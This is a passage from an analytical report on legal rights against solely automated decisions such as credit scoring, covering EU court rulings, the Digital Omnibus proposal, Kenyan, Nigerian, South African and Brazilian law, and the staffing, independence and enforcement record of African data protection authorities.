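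The word "solely" causes the most trouble, because almost any company can put an employee somewhere in the process. Under guidelines that European DPAs adopted in 2018, a person's involvement therefore counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the outcome and consider the relevant data. An effect is similarly significant under the guidelines if, for example, it is long-lasting or shuts someone out of an opportunity. A refused mortgage clearly qualifies, but an advert for shoes normally does not.

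The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

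Other articles require the organisation to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The CJEU reads this as a prohibition in principle, although the GDPR calls it a right. A company that makes a forbidden decision breaks the law even if nobody objects, so a DPA does not have to wait for a complaint.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

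SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she believed were wrong.

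SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

OQ complained to the DPA of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken Germany's rules on scoring. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

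The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It found the word "decision" broad enough to cover a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The effect on OQ, the loan applicant, was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

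The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, because it had made no decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated it. If two companies split an automated decision this way, the applicant could not get an explanation from either.

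Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. German law requires scorers to use a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores based on addresses alone. But the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the provision regulates the use of a score and not its creation. The CJEU sent that question back, adding that a national law authorising scoring must include safeguards against errors and discrimination and cannot fix in advance how to balance the company's interests against the individual's. Michalsons, a South African law firm, notes that the case was continuing in Wiesbaden for this reason.

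The judgment does not define "strongly". It clearly covers a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is hard to say whether it covers one that refuses 60 per cent of them.

The CJEU also held that courts must fully review a DPA's decision on a complaint, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that judges should check only whether the DPA had handled the complaint properly. This helps people like OQ, whose DPA had sided with the company.

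### Dun & Bradstreet: what explanation a person is owed

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least to explain properly why it could not. The customer then tried to enforce that ruling, and the court responsible for enforcement asked the CJEU what information the company had to hand over.

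In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what a company must tell a customer about an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

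A simple scoring model shows why this can be more useful than a formula. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 300 points. It adds 10 points for each month the applicant has had the same phone number and 4 for each mobile payment in the past month, and subtracts 60 for each late repayment. It lends to anyone with at least 500 points. An applicant with 12 months, 20 payments and one late repayment scores 440. The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan without the late repayment, or if she had kept her number for another six months. If the late repayment never happened, she would then know to dispute that record.

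Real models may use hundreds of factors that affect one another, so many different changes could have produced an approval. The company would choose which changes to mention and has some incentive to leave out an embarrassing one.

Trade secrets were the other issue. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a company's business or trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet relied on this to withhold its calculation logic and exact data sources, as the German blog datenschutz notizen explains. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the DPA or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The DPA therefore needs someone who can read a scoring model, even in a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

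### The employee who only signs

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Uber drivers in Europe challenged this practice after the company deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. Judges can evidently recognize a nominal review, but the drivers had to appeal to get that ruling.

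DPAs have since tried to agree on what a real review requires. In September 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly, which has over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries as members, adopted a resolution on meaningful human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) describes its main considerations:

- Agency: the reviewer can act independently and has effective control over the decision.
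- Clarity of role: the reviewer knows in advance whether the job is to accept, reject or change the system's output.
- Knowledge: the reviewer has the training to evaluate the output and knows when it needs extra scrutiny.
- Resources: the reviewer has enough of them to do the job.
- Timing: the review takes place when it can still affect the outcome or limit the harm.
- Accountability: the employer judges reviewers by whether they carried out the review, not by which way they decided.

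A loan officer who has to approve 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, so the review would probably fail on resources. If the bank also marks down officers who overrule the software, the review fails on agency and accountability too.

The resolution also treats review after a decision as only one part of oversight, which can take place throughout the process. This matters for lending because someone who is refused a loan may never ask for a review.

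The resolution is not binding, but the Assembly adopted it almost unanimously, with the US Federal Trade Commission the only recorded abstention. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa among the countries covered by a companion resolution on AI training, so the text should have some influence on their DPAs. An inspector could use the resolution's considerations to request evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on each file and how often they change the result. A lender whose reviewers had changed none of the last 10,000 refusals would need to explain why.

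### Five years for one credit score

OQ complained on 18 October 2018. The Hesse DPA took more than 19 months to reject the complaint, and another 16 months passed before the Wiesbaden court referred the case. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023, over five years after the complaint, but the ruling did not end the case. SCHUFA maintained that it had erased the disputed score by then.

Some of this delay should not recur. SCHUFA was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and later complainants can rely on the ruling. But even a one-year wait is too long for someone who needs money for rent or stock.

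Both rulings also depended on an individual who kept pursuing the case, in Austria over a very cheap phone contract. Most people try another lender when one turns them down. In theory a DPA can enforce the prohibition without a complaint, but the Hesse authority found nothing wrong even when it had a detailed one.

### Discrimination that one refusal does not reveal

Article 22 also works badly against discrimination, because it protects one person against one decision. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are equally likely to repay apply to the same lender, and its software refuses 400 of the women and 300 of the men. The lender could truthfully tell each refused woman that she had made too few mobile payments. None of them would learn that the payment rule excludes more women than men, perhaps because more women trade in cash or share a phone.

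Under Recital 71, organisations should prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, genetic or health status and sexual orientation, but the list omits sex. Other European laws prohibit sex discrimination, though a DPA may not be responsible for enforcing them. As with the Brazilian bank's loan officer, finding a pattern of discrimination takes an audit of many applications.

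TechCabal reports an audit of ten African credit-scoring algorithms that would be valuable evidence here if it were sound. It attributes the audit to a publication called the Advanced Research Journal but does not explain how the researchers got access to the algorithms, how many applications they examined, or whether the 23 per cent lower approval rate for women at one Nigerian lender is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points.

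Women's repayment record, reportedly 17 per cent better than men's, is also difficult to interpret. A lender has repayment data only for the people it accepted. Women who received loans might have repaid better because the lender held them to a stricter standard, which would be discrimination, or because the women and men who applied differed in other ways. Until others can check the audit's method, its figures are not reliable evidence of bias in African lending.

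### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. At present, automated decisions are generally banned, with exceptions. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, said in its position paper *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wanted to move away from this. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) made the same criticism. Under the Commission's version, such decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met" (reproduced with the Council's edits in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026).

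The change of wording would probably have a limited effect, since the conditions of contract, legal authorisation and consent would stay. It could still affect doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly.

The more practical change is to the contract exception. A lender that relies on it today has to argue that automation is necessary, and a customer can object that loan officers have long made such decisions. The Commission's proposal would defeat that objection by letting a decision count as necessary for the contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then fully automate decisions much more easily, although customers could still demand human intervention afterwards.

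The Council, which represents the member states, has changed its position during the process. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed a draft of the Council's first compromise text because it no longer weakened Article 22. By June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its explanatory recital included the easier test for contracts. It added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

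The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament had not done so when White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* described the Council's deal the next day. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026.

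A European amendment to Article 22 would not change any African statute. Kenya's and Nigeria's laws follow the article's existing wording, so the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, which interpreted that wording, would remain a useful guide to them. Lenders would presumably cite the newer European rule in response to arguments based on SCHUFA.

### The African and Brazilian versions

Early African data protection laws did not single out AI. *African data protection laws and artificial intelligence*, a chapter Hennemann finished in January 2021, found that in Kenya, Mauritius, South Africa, Ghana and Tunisia, AI was covered only by the general rules on personal data, including Kenya's rules on automated decisions. These rules differ in ways that matter to someone who has been refused a loan.

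| Law | Decisions covered | When an organisation may automate them | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Contract, law or explicit consent | Human intervention, a hearing for their point of view, and a way to contest the decision |
| Kenya, section 35 | Solely automated, with legal or significant effects | Contract, law or consent | Written notice, then reconsideration or a new decision that is not solely automated |
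| Nigeria, section 37 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Contract, law or consent | The same as under the GDPR |
| South Africa, section 71 | Solely automated and based on a profile, with legal consequences or a substantial effect | Contract, law or code of conduct, with conditions | A chance to make representations, with enough information about the logic to do so |
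| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated, affecting the person's interests | No general ban | A review, and clear information about the criteria, subject to trade secrets |

Section 71 of South Africa's POPIA lists creditworthiness among the things a profile may describe. POPIA also protects companies, so a small firm turned down by a bank's software can rely on the section. Consent is not among the exceptions, so a lender cannot avoid the section by having customers tick a box.

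Under the contract exception in section 71, a lender needs to do nothing more if its software gives customers what they asked for. If the software refuses them, the lender must have appropriate measures to protect their legitimate interests, including a chance to make representations and enough information about the underlying logic to do so. However, the section does not require a human to read the representations, so a lender could feed them back into its software and argue that it had complied.

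The exception for codes of conduct could strengthen or weaken this protection. An industry code could require a trained person to review every contested refusal, or it could require only a web form. Much depends on how closely the Information Regulator reads the industry's draft.

Brazil's law has a similar weakness. The original 2018 text gave people the right to have a natural person review automated decisions, but a later amendment dropped the requirement that the reviewer be human. Congress tried to restore it, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change in 2019. A Brazilian bank can therefore argue that a second program can do the review. On the other hand, the right covers any solely automated decision that affects someone's interests, however slightly. The Brazilian DPA can also audit secret systems for discrimination, a power that Article 22 doesn't expressly provide.

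Kenya's section 35 is better than the GDPR in one respect, because it requires the organisation to tell people in writing afterwards that software alone made the decision. Without this notice, a borrower may not realise there is anything to contest. TechCabal reports that proposed amendments to Kenya's Act would also expand people's ability to object to solely automated decisions.

It is much less clear that anyone enforces these rights. None of the enforcement cases in Tsebee and Oloyede's IAPP article, such as Kenya's suspension of Worldcoin, is a ruling on the right concerning automated decisions. The article dates from about 2024, and an African DPA may have decided such a case since. But the right still appears largely untested in Africa, and nobody can be sure how an African court would read "solely".

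### A refused loan in Nairobi

Suppose a woman who sells vegetables in Nairobi applies for a loan of 5,000 shillings (about $38) through a phone app. The app reads her mobile money history, gets a score from a credit bureau, and rejects her application within a minute, without any employee seeing it.

Section 35 probably applies. A sum this small might seem insignificant to a lawyer, but it could buy her a week's stock. European law gives her some support, since recital 71 uses an online credit refusal as its example and the Austrian customer's contract was worth only €10 a month. But the CJEU did not have to decide whether such a small contract was significant enough, and its rulings do not bind a Kenyan court.

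The right first entitles her to written notice that software alone made the decision. If the app only displays "Sorry, you do not qualify", the lender has arguably broken the Act, but she is unlikely to know this, and many refused borrowers would take the matter no further.

If she objects, the lender will probably defend its use of automation. It could say that automatic scoring is necessary for the contract because the fee on such a small loan would not cover a loan officer's time. It could also say that she consented when she accepted the app's terms, but this would be a weaker defence, because Kenya's Act defines consent as express, free, specific and informed, and she had to accept the terms before she could apply.

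Even if one of these exceptions applies, section 35 appears to let her ask the lender to review the decision. She should ask for a new decision that is not solely automated, because a lender could "reconsider" simply by running the same model again. The Act requires a response only within a reasonable period. A loan officer might still glance at the same score and confirm the refusal. She would have little proof that the review was nominal unless the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner obtained the lender's records.

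An explanation may do more for a rejected loan applicant. Kenya's 2021 data protection regulations require organisations that make automated decisions to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, and they give an organisation seven days to answer a request for access to personal data. If the answer shows an unpaid loan that the applicant repaid in March, she can have the record corrected and apply again, and this time she may well get the money. The right is most useful in cases like this, where a specific, provable mistake caused the refusal.

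The lender might instead reply that the credit bureau produced the score and only the bureau can explain it. The CJEU closed this gap in SCHUFA. The applicant could argue that the bureau made the decision because the lender refuses almost everyone with a low score. Section 35 is close enough to Article 22 for the argument to work, but Kenyan judges would not have to accept it.

She can then complain to the Data Commissioner, who must conclude an investigation within the Act's 90-day limit. If the Office can meet that deadline, she will wait far less than the 19 months OQ waited in Hesse. The Commissioner could order the lender to provide the notice, the explanation or a proper review, and could award compensation if she suffered damage. The lender could appeal to the High Court, and the appeal might take much longer.

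The Commissioner could not order the lender to give her the loan. Lenders remain free to refuse credit, so a fair and well-explained review can still end in a refusal. Three months after applying, she has probably borrowed from someone else, perhaps at a higher price.

If the data were correct but the model undervalued women who trade in cash, her complaint would not reveal the problem. The explanation would correctly cite her low number of mobile payments. To find the problem, the Commissioner would have to use the Office's general audit powers to compare the lender's decisions on all its applicants. Her complaint could give the Office a reason to do that, but section 35 does not require it to.

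## Do these authorities have the staff, money and independence?

To audit a lender's software for discrimination, an authority needs a statistician and a lawyer who can defend its demand for the files, and both must spend weeks away from handling complaints. Most African authorities seem to be short of such people, but it is hard to tell how short because many authorities publish little about themselves.

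### Staff and budgets

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) does not give its headcount or budget in its 69-page *Nigeria Data Protection Commission Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report does record 54 courtesy visits, 201 social media posts and 54,180 people trained.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office employs roughly 1,000 people, about 15 for every million inhabitants. Nigeria, with more than 230 million people, would need over 3,000 staff to match that ratio. When Brazil turned the ANPD into an agency in September 2025, it created 200 specialist posts, about one per million Brazilians, on top of a small existing staff. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and does not handle public complaints, had more than 100 technical staff that year. Such ratios overstate the capacity of authorities in small countries. Mauritius could match the British ratio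 with fewer than 20 people, but they would have to cover law, investigations, registration and computing.

The available African figures are mostly old. According to Abdulrauf's *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*, South Africa's Information Regulator had R27 million for 2018/19, less than half a rand per inhabitant, and expected the same for the next year. It also had to enforce the access-to-information law from that budget, and it complained to the National Assembly that it had no permanent office. In March 2026 Cenfri still described funding shortfalls there and trouble keeping skilled staff.

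Mauritius was also short of staff. Its data protection commissioner reported a "severe insufficiency of human resources" in 2018, and a year later two more employees had left for better jobs.

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) warned in its strategic plan that it would be 76 per cent short of the resources it needed if the government kept to its spending plans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *African DPAs Strategies Report* (2022). By April 2026 the ODPC had seven regional offices and a presence in nine Huduma Centres, where Kenyans go for government services, according to its *Data Bulletin* (2026). People in towns such as Kisii can now get help with complaints without travelling to Nairobi, but these local offices do not give the ODPC staff who can test a credit model.

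Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the law committee of Senegal's National Assembly, told a workshop of francophone authorities in Dakar that their real challenge was getting adequate resources, allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reported on 7 September. He gave no figures. Parliaments vote on budgets, so he is better placed than most to address the problem.

Data protection authorities outside Africa are also short of staff and money. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson (2022) describe regulators with small budgets and "skeleton staff" across the more than sixty countries that had passed or proposed data protection laws since 2018. For a report published in June 2024, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff of authorities in all 27 member states. Many said they had too few people and too little money, and that complaints took up time they wanted for their own investigations.

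An understaffed authority in Europe works slowly, but Lesotho still had no commission at all in March 2026, 15 years after passing its data protection law. Borrowers there have legal rights but nobody to enforce them. Such cases are becoming rarer. Abdulrauf, whose research dates mostly from 2021, found some kind of enforcement body in only about 16 of the 36 African countries with a law. In April 2026, CIPIT counted 37 working authorities for 44 laws.

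### Nigeria's workload

The NDPC's annual report has better figures on the Commission's work than on its means.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 117 | 177 | 213 | 146 |
| Awareness programmes | 63 | 70 | 121 | 108 |
| Licensed compliance firms | 138 | 163 | 246 | 306 |
| Registered organisations of major importance | not given | not given | 36,052 | 38,661 |
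| Compliance revenue (₦ million) | 94.4 | 325 | 1,500 | 4,990 |

The Commission's investigations fell by almost a third in 2025, to about one for every 265 registered organisations. These organisations also filed fewer yearly audit returns, down from 4,691 for 2023–2024 to 3,327 for 2024–2025. The drop in investigations could reflect overstretched staff, longer cases, or the Commission's stated preference for a "restorative rather than punitive approach".

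The Commission stretches its staff by licensing private firms to help organisations comply and prepare their audit returns. There were 306 of these firms in 2025. This gives the Commission far more people checking compliance than it could pay for itself, but the organisation under audit hires the firm, so a firm that reports too many problems may lose the client. Commission staff still have to read the returns critically. The Commission's head, Vincent Olatunji, said at a summit in Lagos in November 2026 that the job would be "absolutely impossible" without partners, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

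The annual report also describes the absence of human review in automated decisions as "quite notorious in credit scoring" and mentions a "strong suspicion" that many people have lost benefits without learning the real reason. The Commission has the legal power to demand lenders' data, but it lacks the analysts to work out how many borrowers this has happened to, and at which lenders.

### Where the figure of 41,000 comes from

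Olatunji told the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, in an interview published on 26 October 2026, that the Commission had 41,000 audit filings and registrations in 2026, up from 630 in its first year, but that this was less than 5 per cent of the expected level. EconoTimes' same-day report on the interview, *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level* (2026), noted that the interview did not separate filings from registrations or explain how the Commission had worked out the expected level.

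If 41,000 is less than 5 per cent, the Commission must have expected more than 820,000. But in April, allAfrica quoted Olatunji saying the Commission had identified "over 500,000" controllers and processors that needed a data protection officer, the employee or contractor who looks after compliance. 41,000 would be about 8 per cent of 500,000.

The 41,000 may not be a count of filings the Commission received in 2026, either. The annual report's 38,661 registrations and 3,327 audit returns add up to 41,988, close enough to suggest that Olatunji may have added figures of this kind. If so, most of the 41,000 had registered in earlier years, and a bank that registered and also filed an audit was counted twice. The comparison with 630 is also doubtful, because TechCabal describes that number as covering only registered data processors, not audits.

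Earlier compliance figures are too inconsistent to settle the matter. Technology Times reports that in 2024 Olatunji put compliance at 6 per cent, citing 32,888 registrations and 4,701 audit reports. Adesanya's *Private Sector Data Compliance at 55%, Public Sector Yet to Reach 20%* reports that the Commission had put it at 55 per cent in the private sector and under 20 per cent in the public sector that June, at the first anniversary of the Act. These figures cannot measure the same thing. The higher pair may describe organisations the Commission had already dealt with, but that is a guess.

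The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but the general picture is probably right. Even if only 500,000 organisations ought to register, more than nine in ten have not, so the register is a poor guide to who is using AI in Nigeria. A DPA cannot ask a lender about its AI if it does not know the lender exists.

### Money from fees and fines

The NDPC's compliance revenue more than tripled in 2025, to ₦4.99 billion (about $3.3 million), or just over one US cent per Nigerian. ITWeb Africa's *Data protection becomes growth sector in Nigeria* gives ₦16.2 billion and the annual report gives ₦25.5 billion, but both figures cover the whole industry of consultants, trainers and auditors, not the Commission's budget.

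Higher charges or fines must account for most of the increase in revenue, because registrations rose by only 7 per cent and audit returns fell. The Commission's 2025 directive set new fees for filing audits, and the Official Gazette shows that the 2023 Act has a section on fees and levies. The annual report does not separate fees from fines.

Fee income could make a DPA less dependent on a minister, but it also gives the DPA a reason to focus on signing up organisations that pay, even when investigating one lender might do more good but bring in no fees. Relying on fines is worse, because a company facing a large fine could argue that the regulator needs the money, and a DPA that hires engineers after one big case might be unable to pay them the next year.

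It is also unclear how much of this money the Commission can spend. TechCabal describes the 2024 income from registrations and fines as revenue for the government. If the treasury keeps it, collecting more fees would not give the Commission more money to hire investigators.

### What independence consists of

Money is only one part of independence in Abdulrauf's study, which sorts the legal requirements into four groups:

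- Powers: a statute creates the authority, which can investigate without anyone's permission. Its members are immune from lawsuits over their official work.
- People: members serve a fixed term, have suitable qualifications, and lose their posts only for reasons the law defines.
- Resources: the authority has enough money and chooses its own staff.
- Accountability: courts can review its decisions, and the state can audit its spending.

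The last group matters because a regulator that answered to nobody would also be dangerous. Abdulrauf builds partly on the work of Graham Greenleaf, a scholar of privacy law, who found that international standards commonly include fixed terms for members and defined grounds for removing them. Fewer standards require parliament to appoint the members, or someone other than the executive to set the budget.

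Abdulrauf then compares the statutes of seven African countries, most of them English-speaking.

| Country | Main protection in the law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Removal requires a finding by a National Assembly committee and a resolution | The regulator must consult the finance minister when appointing staff |
| Kenya | Six-year term; the National Assembly approves the appointment | Vague grounds for removal, such as "incompetence" |
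| Mauritius | Nobody may direct or control the office | The law is silent on where the budget comes from |
| Ghana | The authority may investigate complaints as it thinks fair | The president alone appoints the board and the director; the minister may direct policy |
| Tunisia | The law recognises financial independence | The budget is attached to a ministry |
| Uganda | The director must have integrity and relevant qualifications | The office sits inside the national IT authority |
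| Zimbabwe | None on independence | The telecommunications regulator does the job |

Zimbabwe's Act requires companies' data protection officers to do their work independently but has no such requirement for the authority that supervises them. In Uganda, the instrument of appointment determines much about the director's position. An acting director led the Ugandan office's visit to its Kenyan counterpart, the ODPC, in March 2026, according to the ODPC's bulletin. An acting director waiting for a permanent appointment has a reason to avoid displeasing whoever will make it.

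A commissioner's qualifications matter more for overseeing AI than Abdulrauf's study suggests. The head of the Mauritian office must be a lawyer with at least five years at the bar. Kenya accepts a degree in law, data science or information technology, so its commissioner could be someone who understands how a model works.

A good statute does not guarantee independence in practice. Abdulrauf treats it as a necessary first step and largely leaves practice to later research. The study quotes the Nigerian digital rights campaigner Gbenga Sesan on the budget: "If you get your money from the ministry, you have no power." South Africa has the strongest law in the table, and the Act lets parliament decide the regulator's funding, but the money still comes through the justice department.

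In an undated report from before Nigeria's 2023 data protection act, Paradigm Initiative called most African authorities "technically subdued by their appointors" or silenced by weak infrastructure, according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*. It also complained that they kept their investigations secret. That secrecy is only indirect evidence that they have been subdued, since an authority may publish nothing because a minister objects or because it has no staff to write reports.

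Kenya is more encouraging. Its first Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, was leaving office in November 2026 after serving the full six-year term under the Act. She told Capital FM, in an interview carried by allAfrica, that when her office first wrote to organisations, some replied "Who are you?" A single completed term is little evidence of how the government would treat a commissioner who stopped one of its projects.

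European governments have also interfered with their authorities, but the EU's highest court can rule against them. It ruled in 2012 that Austria had tied its authority too closely to the Federal Chancellery, and in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its commissioner's term early. When Niger abolished its authority, the African Union had no specialist data protection body that could press the government to reverse the decision.

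### When the state runs the system

Weak independence does the most harm when the government is the one using the AI. Suppose Ghana's communications ministry used software to block mobile accounts it suspected of fraud, and the software blocked thousands of honest traders. Under the 2012 Act, the ministry has a representative on the DPA's board, the minister may give the board directions on policy, and the director's job security depends on a letter of appointment from the president.

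Officials could slow this case down without breaking the law. The minister could direct the board to wait for a review of fraud policy, which is arguably a policy matter. The finance minister, who approves part of the DPA's funding, could approve less next year. The director might anticipate this and investigate a hotel's cameras instead. That last possibility is the hardest to detect because it involves no refused request or cancelled inspection.

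In Nigeria, the state also appears to be the controller least visible to the regulator. Of the 2,224 audits that the annual report breaks down by sector, 897 came from finance and 42 from the public sector. The breakdown leaves out about 1,100 returns counted elsewhere in the report, so the public sector's true share could differ somewhat. But the Commission's estimates also put the public sector well behind, and Olatunji has called weak compliance by ministries and agencies a critical problem, according to Tech and Biz. In 2025, President Bola Tinubu ordered all of them to comply. The order helps, but a regulator that needs the president's backing to get paperwork from a ministry would struggle to oversee software run by the president's office.

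A DPA in this position can still publish its findings if the law lets it report to parliament or the public without a minister's approval. It can also issue enforcement notices, as South Africa's regulator did against the justice department. Neither step costs much, but both require a head whom the government cannot easily dismiss. In cases about police systems, exemptions in the statute may stop the DPA however independent it is.

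### What money would fix

Low pay is the quickest of these problems to fix, because a government could raise salaries in its next budget. Tech and Biz reports that Olatunji also listed low pay for the Commission's staff and a lack of qualified experts among its problems. In Mauritius, staff left for better jobs. The obstacle to raising pay may be the civil service. Kenya's Public Service Commission has a large role in staffing the ODPC, so the Data Commissioner cannot simply match a bank's offer to a good engineer.

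Expertise takes longer to build. According to Olatunji's April figures, the number of certified data protection officers in Nigeria rose from fewer than 1,000 to over 10,000 in three years. At roughly 3,000 a year, it would take more than 150 years to provide one for each of the 500,000 organisations, unless officers work for several. Their training covers legal principles, data subjects' rights and security, which are different skills from testing a model. With enough money, a DPA could hire a university team for a single audit within months, but building and keeping its own team of five or six specialists would probably take several years.

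More money would do less to solve other problems. Jumaa and Faturoti, in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, blame inconsistent enforcement on limited capacity, but also on fragmented regulation and low public awareness. Awareness campaigns are cheap but work slowly, and fixing fragmented regulation requires new laws. Lesotho's problem is probably political, since it could surely have appointed a small commission in 15 years if it had wanted one. A larger budget would not give Kenya its own cloud computing industry either. Kassait called negotiations with international technology companies "lopsided" because Kenya relies on other countries' infrastructure.

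### Whether a new AI body would escape the shortage

A new AI regulator would depend on the same treasury. IAPP's *How DPA budget and staffing levels mirror national differences in GDP* used a 2017 census of privacy regulators and found that their budgets and staff numbers tended to follow national income and population. The data are old and cover only privacy regulators, but the reason is unlikely to have changed. A poor country has less to spend on all its regulators, including any new one for AI.

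Nigeria's telecommunications regulator is a well-funded exception. The House of Representatives approved ₦479.5 billion for its 2026 budget, according to BusinessDay's *Reps approve N479.5bn NCC budget for 2026*. That is about 96 times the NDPC's compliance revenue for 2025, and the ₦124.4 billion for recurrent spending alone is 25 times that revenue. The money comes from licences, radio spectrum and yearly levies on operators, so a regulator in a poor country can have a large budget if it controls something that profitable companies must pay for.

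An AI body would have no asset like radio spectrum to sell. It could charge local companies for registering their systems, but the fees would burden start-ups most, and the foreign developers with the largest revenues might have no local office to bill. Kenya's AI Bill relied mainly on parliamentary allocations and donations. An AI body might attract more donors than a privacy office because AI is fashionable, but grants run out and donors have their own preferences.

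Some would relieve an overloaded DPA by putting AI oversight inside the telecommunications regulator, which already handles data protection in Zimbabwe. The oversight staff would have money and engineers from the first day, but they would work for an institution funded by fees from the operators it regulates, some of which use AI to detect fraud and answer customers.

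## What have African authorities enforced?

Despite their small budgets, African DPAs have acted against Meta and the company behind Worldcoin, as well as one of South Africa's four largest banks. Two DPAs have restricted facial recognition. African DPAs have had mixed results in court, and none of their best-known cases was about whether an algorithm had made a fair decision.

### Facial recognition in Morocco and Senegal

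Morocco's DPA imposed a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition in 2019 and later extended it to the end of 2020, according to IAPP. Because the moratorium covered the technology as a whole, the authority did not have to prove that any particular camera system had harmed someone. The authority also published two opinions on facial recognition in 2020.

A moratorium suits a regulator with few inspectors, but it works only if the regulator would notice violations, and IAPP mentions no inspections or penalties. The moratorium was also temporary. Tech Hive Advisory reports that, according to the authority's president, work on an instrument covering data protection and AI began in March 2025, more than four years after the moratorium ended.

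Senegal's case was much narrower. In 2023 a company asked the DPA for permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition. The DPA refused because of the privacy risks and issued a directive limiting the use of biometric data at work. Because the company had to ask first, the DPA could stop the monitoring before it began, without an inspection, a fine or a court case.

This method is weak because a company can install cameras without asking. The authority also seems to refuse few requests. In one recent quarter it handled 31 requests and issued 27 authorisations, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Some of the other four may have been pending.

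### Kenya and Worldcoin

Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings ($54) to let a device called the Orb scan their faces and irises. The scan gave each person a digital identity meant to prove they were human. The High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024) sets out the early history of the case, which lasted more than three years.

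| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DPA | Told the company to restrict processing for at least 60 days, and for longer if it had no clear lawful basis |
| September 2022 | DPA | Registered the company as a controller |
| May 2023 | DPA | Issued a notice to stop |
| August 2023 | Government, then High Court | Halted the scanning, then barred any use of the data |
| September 2023 | DPA | Cancelled the registration and issued an enforcement notice |
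| January 2024 | High Court | Ordered the company to preserve the data, as the DPA had asked |
| By June 2024 | Public prosecutor | Closed the criminal case |
| May 2025 | High Court | Banned further collection and ordered deletion |
| January 2026 | DPA | Confirmed the deletion |

The 2023 suspension is weaker evidence than is often claimed that an African DPA can stop a large foreign project. The DPA had already told Worldcoin twice to restrict or stop its processing, and the company had carried on. Its representatives replied to the June 2022 letter that it would continue, and the DPA registered the company less than three months later.

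In January 2024 the judge, Kanyi Kimondo, blamed the DPA for this. He wrote that the breaches "speak volumes about the laxity" of the DPA, and called its later cancellation and enforcement notice an attempt to cover up its negligence. By the time the DPA acted, the iris codes were in the United States and the images in Italy or South Africa, all controlled by the Worldcoin Foundation, which had not registered in Kenya. Kimondo still granted the preservation order, because he doubted that people who received tokens for a scan had given full and informed consent.

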